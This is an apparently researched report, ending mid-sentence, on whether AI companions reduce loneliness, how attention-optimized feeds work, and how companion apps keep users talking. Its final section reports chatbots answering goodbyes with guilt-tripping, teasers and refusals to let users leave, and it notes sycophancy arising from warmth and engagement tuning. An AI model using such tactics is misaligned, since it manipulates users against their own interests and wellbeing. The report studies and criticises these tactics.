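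The experiments partly support both sides. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased sadness at separation and the wish to talk between sessions. The shift in preferences in the ChatGPT trial suggests that people may begin turning to an assistant when they are distressed. None of these studies tested whether an assistant works as a secure base. If it did, one might expect a month of warm conversations to improve people's emotional or social health, but it didn't. Kirk and colleagues think displacement, where a habit takes time from healthier ones, may describe their results better than addiction.

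Emotional reliance can do harm without meeting either definition. The woman who stops phoning her sister isn't an addict, and her attachment to ChatGPT may be slight. By contrast, Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to a companion that runs on ChatGPT. She was working with a human therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged less than half an hour a day.

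## Do conversations with chatbots make people less lonely?

People usually feel less lonely right after talking to a caring chatbot. But longer trials have found no lasting benefit, and in the largest one, a month of personal conversations left people lonelier.

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less connection with other people than one wants. It differs from isolation, which an observer could measure by counting visits from friends or dinners eaten alone. Someone who sees friends often can still be lonely, and a chatbot could change how lonely people feel without changing how often they see anyone.

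### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a set of six studies, provides the best evidence of a benefit. In one study, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion called Jessie, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points with Jessie and 7.1 with the stranger, and rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing. In another group, Jessie posed as a human. Most of that group didn't believe this, but among the 32 people who did, loneliness fell by 9.9 points.

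Watching YouTube lowered loneliness by 3.1 points. That drop fell just short of statistical significance, but the group had only 37 people, so the study is weak evidence that a chatbot reduces loneliness more than a video does. The stranger was another paid participant typing into the same app, so the study compared the chatbot with only a minimal form of human company. Still, Jessie ran on a version of GPT-3, so even an old model could provide this relief.

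A week-long study used GPT-4 and gave Jessie a memory. People chatted for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each session, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points per session, or 0.20 standard deviations. A third group, who predicted how they would feel without chatting, expected a drop of 4.4 points. The drop was largest on the first day and stayed about the same for the rest of the week.

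But most of the loneliness must have returned by the next day's session, because seven lasting drops of 5.9 points would have taken the average score from about 37 to below zero. Scores did fall over the week, but at least as fast in the control group.

To find out what produces the relief, De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 people one of three GPT-4 chatbots. One, called Jessie, was caring and friendly. Another, called an "AI assistant", would discuss any topic, but in formal, unemotional language. The third handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't change significantly with the third chatbot.

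People also felt more heard by Jessie (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25), meaning that Jessie seemed to respond with more attention, empathy and respect. In a statistical model, feeling heard explained more of the difference in relief than how competently the chatbot conversed. That doesn't prove that feeling heard caused the relief, because people rated both after the same conversation. If feeling heard does reduce loneliness, a businesslike pocket assistant would do little to help. A warmer one might do more, but in Kirk and colleagues' experiments warmth also increased attachment and sycophancy.

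### Trials lasting two weeks or more

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, the students either texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Students who chatted with Sam felt better afterwards than those who journaled, but at the end of the two weeks they were no less lonely than the journal writers.

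Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to express empathy in return when their partner was a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. But the human pairs had the advantage of meeting in person at the start, as Metko notes in a summary of the trial for the newsletter BrainPost. Students were also asked to send only one meaningful message a day, so Sam's users may have had far less conversation than Jessie's.

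Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. They averaged 6.6 days a week, and 85% finished. Replika made no significant difference to their loneliness or social health, a measure of how they felt about their relationships and community. But with fewer than 80 people left in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of almost half a standard deviation or more, so it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

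People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends. But they scored no higher than other users on social health, which suggests that people may be poor judges of how a companion chatbot affects their social lives.

The largest trial found that personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. By the end, those assigned to the conversations were also less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that,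 on average, they enjoyed the conversations.

The researchers' plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, explained why the conversations might help as well as why they might hurt. An AI might help people put their worries into words and give them the confidence to see more of their friends. It could also keep them dwelling on their problems or replace those friends. The results were consistent with both of these harms.

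The harm may have been small. The researchers planned a trial big enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which would move a person in the middle of the group past only about 2 in every 100 others. An effect can be statistically clear in such a trial and still matter little to most people. The researchers also relied on participants' own counts of the days they had talked to an AI.

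The trial also didn't include people who spent the month writing about their feelings in a notebook, so some of the harm may come from thinking about personal troubles every day, with or without an AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, making people a little less inclined to go out or call someone.

### Two weeks without an assistant

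People may also spend less time with other people because they use an assistant, even if they use it only for practical tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. About 84% said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

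Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who gave up AI for two weeks than among those who gave it up for a day. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and the gap in time spent socializing grew over the two weeks. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working didn't change significantly. When asked what had changed, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

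Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but the drop didn't depend on how much time they spent with it each day. Perhaps people gradually start taking any question to an assistant first.

The effect is small and the evidence has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who had just given up AI for two weeks may have expected to become more sociable. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn much more. Of the people in the two-week group who finished, 81% avoided AI throughout. The others' lapses would usually make the effect look smaller than it was.

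### People who choose chatbots for company

Randomized trials last weeks, but people may use a companion for years. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. They surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, and let them use chatbots as they liked.

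Folk and Dunn's results depended on the measure. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use didn't predict a significant loss of connection. Instead, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

Both results could be true. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and chatbots may then make them feel more alone without causing them to lose many relationships within a year. But these results are correlations, and a person's answer to a single question can change after a bad week. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analyses were exploratory.

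Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* describes a study of 1,131 people who used Character.AI, where users design and talk to chatbot characters. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but more than half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some participants also donated chat sessions, more than 80% of which revolved around emotional and social support. Researchers who only ask people why they use a chatbot would miss much of this.

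Intense use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, especially if they used chatbots for companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with chatbots also tended to have lower well-being, although confiding in other people is usually associated with higher well-being. One of the researchers, Yutong Zhang, compares AI companionship to a "social snack" that satisfies for a while but doesn't nourish.

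These are correlations too, despite the article's title. A survey by the French research institute CRÉDOC (2026) found that 40% of people who used AI for emotional relationships said they always or often felt alone, but some of them were surely lonely before they started.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Design | Duration | Comparison | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, week-long study | Randomized, 1,072 people | 1 week | Answering daily questions | Jessie, on GPT-4 | Less lonely just after each chat |
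| Li's student trial, UBC | Randomized, 296 people | 2 weeks | Texting a peer, or a journal | Sam, a custom chatbot | No better than a journal; only peer texting helped |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Randomized, 183 people | 3 weeks | Word games | Replika | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Randomized, 12,365 people | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Any AI tool | Lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues | Randomized, 625 people | 2 weeks | One day without AI | AI assistants, taken away | Less lonely without AI |
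| Folk and Dunn | Repeated surveys, over 2,000 people | 12 months | Same people over time | Chatbots used socially | More use predicted loneliness on one measure of two |
| Character.AI study, Stanford | Survey and chat logs, 1,131 people | No follow-up | Users with different habits | Character.AI | Lower well-being among heavy users with few confidants |

Much of the disagreement comes from when the researchers measured loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues measured it minutes after a conversation, and most of the others measured it after weeks. In Li's trial, students felt better after chatting with Sam but were no less lonely two weeks later. Kirk and colleagues found that warm conversations improved people's mood at first but had not improved their emotional or social health after a month.

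The comparison matters too. In the 15-minute experiment, De Freitas and colleagues told everyone to avoid other social contact, so Jessie had no chance to take a friend's place. Fréget and colleagues compared AI conversations with ordinary life, which includes dinners with friends, so their trial could detect any company that people lost. This may be the best explanation for why a chatbot that helps in a laboratory could do harm at home. (The month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues can't help here, because everyone in it used a chatbot.)

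Assigning people to use a chatbot may also make it look worse than it is for those who choose one. People who choose a companion app can use it only when they want to talk, whereas Fréget and colleagues asked their participants to discuss something personal every day for four weeks. Studies of people who choose chatbots avoid this problem, but they can't easily separate the chatbot's effects from those of the troubles that led people to it.

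The chatbot's manner could also matter. The French participants picked their own tools, and some may have talked to something closer to De Freitas and colleagues' formal assistant than to Jessie. That might explain a smaller benefit, but it doesn't explain why people became lonelier.

### Who might still benefit

A chatbot is most likely to help people when it doesn't replace conversation with other people. A first-year student who confides in Sam loses a chance to confide in a possible friend, but a housebound widower awake at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student trial, told UBC that AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

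The evidence that chatbots make people less lonely is thin. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. That drop is weak evidence by itself that the chatbot helped, because loneliness also fell among participants in De Freitas and colleagues' study who only answered questions each day. In the Character.AI study, the users who fared badly were heavy users with few confidants, which gives some reason for worry. A randomized trial with isolated people could show whether chatbots made these users worse off or they were already struggling.

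Such a trial should also include a human alternative. De Freitas and colleagues cite a program in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell within four weeks. There is better evidence for this kind of service than for chatbots. But where no such service exists, an isolated person may be choosing between a chatbot and sitting alone, which made De Freitas and colleagues' participants lonelier after 15 minutes.

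## What happened when recommender systems were optimized for attention?

Social media companies that tuned their feeds to hold attention succeeded, partly by showing people angrier posts. In one large experiment, about a third of social media use came from problems with self-control. The effects on people's mood and politics have been smaller and harder to establish.

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees. They have shaped social media for years, so they have a much longer record than assistants. They are also relevant to a capability plateau, because a system can hold people's attention without being able to reason or converse.

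### How a feed ranks posts

The simplest feed shows the newest posts first, from accounts the user has chosen to follow. A ranked feed instead predicts what the user will do with each available post. Twitter's system in April 2023 made ten such predictions, including whether the user would reply, repost or linger for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. With three predictions, the formula is:

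score = (click weight × chance of a click) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (time weight × expected minutes)

Suppose the weights are 1 for a click, 10 for a reply and 0.5 for each minute, and the system has three posts to show a woman on her lunch break. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score | Her own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
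| A stranger insults the party she votes for | 40% | 12% | 1.0 | 2.1 | Third |
| A recipe video | 20% | 1% | 1.6 | 1.1 | Second |
| Her cousin is moving nearby | 30% | 5% | 0.4 | 1.0 | First |

The feed puts the insult at the top and the cousin's post at the bottom, the reverse of the order she would choose on reflection. Changing the weights can't put the cousin's post first, because the insult scores higher on all three predictions. If the company ignored replies, the recipe would come first and the cousin's post would still be last. The company would need different information, such as her answer when asked which posts she was glad to have seen.

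### Chips and salad

A company could produce this result without being greedy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests may have been hoping the host would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been kind if it had held salad.

Their model describes a person who looks at one item after another and has two sets of preferences. Whenever an item appeals to impulse, the person goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, the person stops to consider whether to continue. The model has four quantities:

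- v is the average value of an item, in the person's considered judgment, while they still want more.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the person still wants more on reflection.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the person has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Impulse may then keep the person there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the person and use up time worth W each. Adding the two phases together gives:

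average items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p makes sessions longer and lowers the benefit. For example, if W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9:

| Moreishness (p) | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 (five-sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0, because the person stops visiting |

A company that measured only session length would see steady progress until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a company can change only a feed's moreishness (how strongly each item makes users want another), the feed with the longest sessions gives users no net benefit.

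Long sessions can also be a good sign. If p stayed at 0 but better posts raised q to 13/14, the person would again see 14 items, but with a benefit of 7. The company would observe the same session length whether the benefit was 1 or 7. The two kinds of change often occur together, because a catchy post may also be a good one. Benefit can then rise with session length up to a point and fall beyond it.

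The model assumes that people can judge accurately whether a visit is worthwhile. It also leaves out habit, which might keep people coming back after they stop benefiting.

### What people click on and what they want

To test whether real users' preferences conflict in this way, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

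The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the newest-first feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Yet people liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. It did worse only on political tweets, which people rated 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the extra time came with almost no gain in satisfaction.

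The researchers also re-sorted each person's tweets by what the person had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but it mostly dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. Asking people what they want might make a feed more pleasant without making it more balanced, just as training on users' ratings can make an assistant more agreeable. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from. A platform with millions could perhaps find polite posts from the other side.

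Removing hostile posts can cost a company money. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) had 742 people install a browser extension. For about half of them, chosen at random, it hid posts and comments that software had classed as toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Over six weeks, it hid about 7% of what they would have seen on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Their time on Facebook fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and they saw 27% fewer ads there. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media, so a company that removed toxic posts when its competitors didn't might lose some of its users' time to them.

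In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts, which fits the chips comparison. But this didn't hold for posts that only contained swearing, which people found more entertaining than clean ones.

A later trial involving two of the same researchers suggests that people can also benefit from posts they dislike. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from some of 664 people for six weeks. Those people's symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and their loneliness increased by 0.34. Hiding the same share of harmless posts had no such effect. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from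 peers and fewer from big accounts. The researchers suspect that people can learn what those around them care about even from hostile posts. If so, neither clicks nor stated preferences reliably measure what is good for someone.

### How much use do people regret?

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates how much of people's social media use goes beyond what they would choose in advance. The researchers ran an experiment in 2020 with around 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

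To test for habit, the researchers paid some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the others, because using less for a while had made it easier to continue.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some people a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Each limit took effect the next day, and the tool blocked the app once its time ran out. The tool was optional, but 89% of the group used it, and the group's average app use fell by 22 minutes a day. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they were happy with how much they used their apps.

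Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and calculated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day on average. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The researchers estimate that this overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off with it.

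The experiment doesn't show how much of the overuse came from ranking. Some people would check their phones too often even if their feeds showed only the newest posts, and the experiment also covered web browsers, which have no feed of their own. The participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook ads at the start of the pandemic, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits. Short videos, which may be especially hard to put down, have become far more popular since then.

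### Does quitting make people happier?

Quitting social media makes people slightly happier on average. In an earlier experiment that Allcott and colleagues cite, people were paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and their self-reported well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* found even smaller benefits in two large trials before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks, rather than for only the first week, improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Doing the same with Instagram improved it by 0.041. Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of effects they tested.

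Reducing use had a similar effect in the 2020 experiment on self-control. The people paid to cut back improved by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better and felt less distracted. Their happiness, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly.

These trials remove everything on a platform, including news from friends, so they can't show what a better feed would do. They also change one person's use while everyone else carries on as before. A teenager who quits Instagram on their own may miss plans that classmates make there, which wouldn't happen if they all quit together.

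### Did the ranking change people's politics?

The first large experiments on feed ranking and politics found almost no effect on political attitudes. Before the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram with a newest-first feed for some users. Those users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Other experiments in the same project, published in 2023, removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources. These also left political attitudes unchanged.

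Gauthier and colleagues suspected that such experiments had come too late, because most users had already spent years with the algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the ranked or the newest-first feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the newest-first feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

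Switching off the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on people's political views, as on Facebook. But people who switched it on moved in a conservative direction on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Neither change affected polarization, meaning how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

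The accounts people followed may explain why the effect went only one way. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations, and people newly switched to it began following conservative activists. Anyone who did would keep seeing those activists' posts in a newest-first feed, so switching the algorithm off would not undo its influence. However, people who had originally chosen the newest-first feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

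Two other experiments did affect polarization, by targeting particular kinds of post (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). In the summer of 2024, a browser extension rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 people, using a language model to pick out political posts that expressed strong hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The rearrangement had no significant effect on how much people used X.

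*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for up to six months. The rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, for example, or added reliable news. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. People's well-being did not change, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

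Several differences could explain why these studies found effects when the Meta experiments did not. Replacing a whole ranking changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted only the posts most likely to stir up hostility. Gauthier and colleagues also asked about current events, and people may change their minds about those more easily than about which party they like. X is also unusually political, and its owner and algorithm differ from Meta's. All the effects were small, but a small shift could matter in a close election if it reached most of a platform's users.

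### The verdict in Los Angeles

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to the companies' platforms as a child. The jury held Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, liable for designing their services to be addictive. The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported.

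Six million dollars is a trivial sum for either company, but plaintiffs have filed thousands of lawsuits making similar claims. The verdict doesn't contradict the experiments in which quitting barely improves people's mood. The jury judged what happened to one person who started as a child, while the experiments measured averages, mostly among adults, and the average effect can be small even if a few people are seriously harmed.

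### From feeds to assistants

An assistant's maker can make the same mistake as the host with the chips. If it tunes the assistant to produce longer conversations or more return visits, it will see the same rise whether the assistant has become more useful or only harder to stop using. But assistants differ from feeds in three ways that affect how far the lesson applies to them.

A feed selects from what people have already posted, whereas an assistant writes its own replies. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a host who can engineer chips to make guests eat as many as possible. The comparison fits an assistant even better, because an assistant can tailor every sentence to one reader. An assistant optimized for attention would probably look different from an angry feed. It has no strangers' quarrels to show, and in the experiments on warmth and sycophancy, people were drawn to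 assistants that were friendly and took their side. The evidence on toxic posts and polarization therefore applies less well to assistants than the evidence on habit and self-control.

People also ask an assistant for help, and their requests show something about what they want on reflection. Someone with a broken door wants it fixed, and a good answer ends the conversation. A long session may then be a sign of failure, and the company could measure success by whether the door now closes. A late-night conversation about a breakup has no clear end point, so the company knows little more than the maker of a feed does about whether another half hour would help the user.

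Finally, some users pay for their assistants by subscription. A company that charges a flat fee earns nothing extra from a longer conversation and has to pay for the computing. It needs users to decide each month that the assistant is worth the money, and they are more likely to think about that decision than about opening an app. In the example with W at 1, a fee equivalent to 3 units of benefit per session would make the user cancel once moreishness passed two-thirds, whereas they would abandon a free service only once it passed five-sixths. So a subscription limits how moreish a company can make its assistant, as long as users judge the benefit correctly and don't keep paying out of habit. It doesn't protect people who use a free version funded by advertising.

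## How do chatbots and companion apps keep people talking?

Some companion apps keep people talking by responding to a goodbye with an attempt to make them feel guilty, a hint of something more to come or a refusal to let them leave. Unlike people closing a social media feed, some chatbot users say goodbye first, which gives the software a last chance to keep them talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

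### 1,200 goodbyes

To see how companion apps respond to goodbyes, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six of them. After four exchanges of small talk, they sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They repeated this with a new account or a fresh conversation each time, until they had 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers read all 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories. The researchers call the goodbyes "real farewells" in the paper's abstract, although the users were simulated.

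PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and is run by a public benefit corporation, never gave one.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
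| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, then told them to say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. The researchers did not test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

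| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The teaser about "one more thing" produced the paper's headline result, a 14-fold increase in messages. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after the chatbot replied with an ordinary goodbye. The teaser kept people only 82 seconds longer. Participants also hadn't chosen to leave at that moment, and someone who needed to go might find the teaser easier to resist.

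The teaser seems to work even without an established bond. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

### Why people stayed, and what it cost

People stayed out of curiosity or to object, not because they were enjoying themselves. After the first experiment, they rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained the reply had made them feel. Curiosity accounted for part of the teaser's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after every tactic but none of the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects, though guilt might matter more to someone who has confided in the same companion for months.

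The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant responded to a chatbot's emotional pleas by reassuring it, "You have been more than enough." Everyone who answered the teaser was curious. Of those the chatbot tried to restrain, a third reacted badly, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?"

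Clinging can drive users away. Restraint and emotional neglect sharply raised people's intention to quit, their readiness to warn others about the app, and their belief that the company deserved to be sued. The teaser, which was the most effective tactic, raised none of these significantly, although people found it more manipulative than a neutral reply. That made it one of the safest tactics for the company. But these people judged a single exchange on a fictional app, and a user who heard about "one more thing" every night might well tire of it.

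### Other ways to bring people back

General-purpose assistants often end an answer with a question or an offer, such as an offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list. This can save the user some typing, but it becomes a way to keep them talking if the assistant holds back something that belonged in the answer. The teaser experiment suggests that holding things back does prolong conversations, but it tested one line in a social chat, so it can't show how much ordinary offers prolong practical ones.

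Most of the evidence that proactive messages draw people in is anecdotal. For example, one user said the messages made a companion seem more like a person.

A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used an app and resets to zero after a missed day, so it gives people a reason to open the app even when they have nothing to say. Evidence that streaks would keep people using companion apps is indirect. Allcott and colleagues found that a few weeks of changed social media use can leave a lasting habit, but their experiment didn't involve streaks or chatbots.

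Apps can also charge for intimacy, for example by reserving romantic conversations for paying users. All the apps in the farewell audit except Flourish sold premium add-ons. Users' distress when Replika removed erotic role-play suggests that some of them cared a great deal about such features, but it doesn't show that charging for them keeps people using an app longer. Charging for intimacy does give a company a reason to let users become attached before asking them for money.

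### Design or training?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the manipulative goodbyes came from. Developers may have written instructions that produced them, or the model may have learned them during tuning. Some may come from fiction, since language models are trained on stories in which jealous lovers grab people by the arm to stop them leaving. Others may come from users, who write many of Character.AI's characters.

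The mix of tactics seems more careless than deliberate. Premature exit was the most common tactic but among the least effective in the experiment. The teaser was far more effective but made up only 16% of manipulative replies. A company that had tested its app's replies to goodbyes would probably use the teaser more. This is weak evidence, because the tactics may work differently on an app's regular users.

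Training on users' behaviour can change how often a chatbot says goodbye. Meta's assistant said "bye" four times as often after Han and colleagues trained it to earn heart emojis from users. Rewarding longer conversations could make a chatbot say goodbye less often.

Evidence from inside a company could separate these causes. If the system prompt or a character's description calls for clinginess, somebody designed it. Engineers could delete those instructions, send the same goodbyes and see whether the manipulative replies stop. If they don't, engineers could test saved copies of the model from before and after each round of tuning. A jump in the rate of manipulative replies after tuning on engagement would point to that tuning, while a high rate in the earliest copy would point to the model's original training text. Records of A/B tests could also show whether the company saw that these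 replies lengthened sessions and kept them for that reason, which would be a design decision even if nobody had planned the behaviour.

### What an extra hour costs

Showing another post in a feed costs almost nothing, but every chatbot reply requires new computation. Character.AI went bankrupt even though its users were among the most engaged of any app. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) cites sworn court figures showing that the company had about 12 million monthly users and that active users averaged about two hours a day. In August 2026, the company earned $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

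Character.ai spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That is about $7 million a month. If all 12 million monthly users had talked for two hours every day, computing would have cost about one cent per hour of conversation, or a sixtieth of a cent per reply at one reply a minute. The true costs per hour and per reply were probably higher, because many monthly users don't open an app every day.

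Whether another hour of conversation is worth a cent to the company depends on how it charges:

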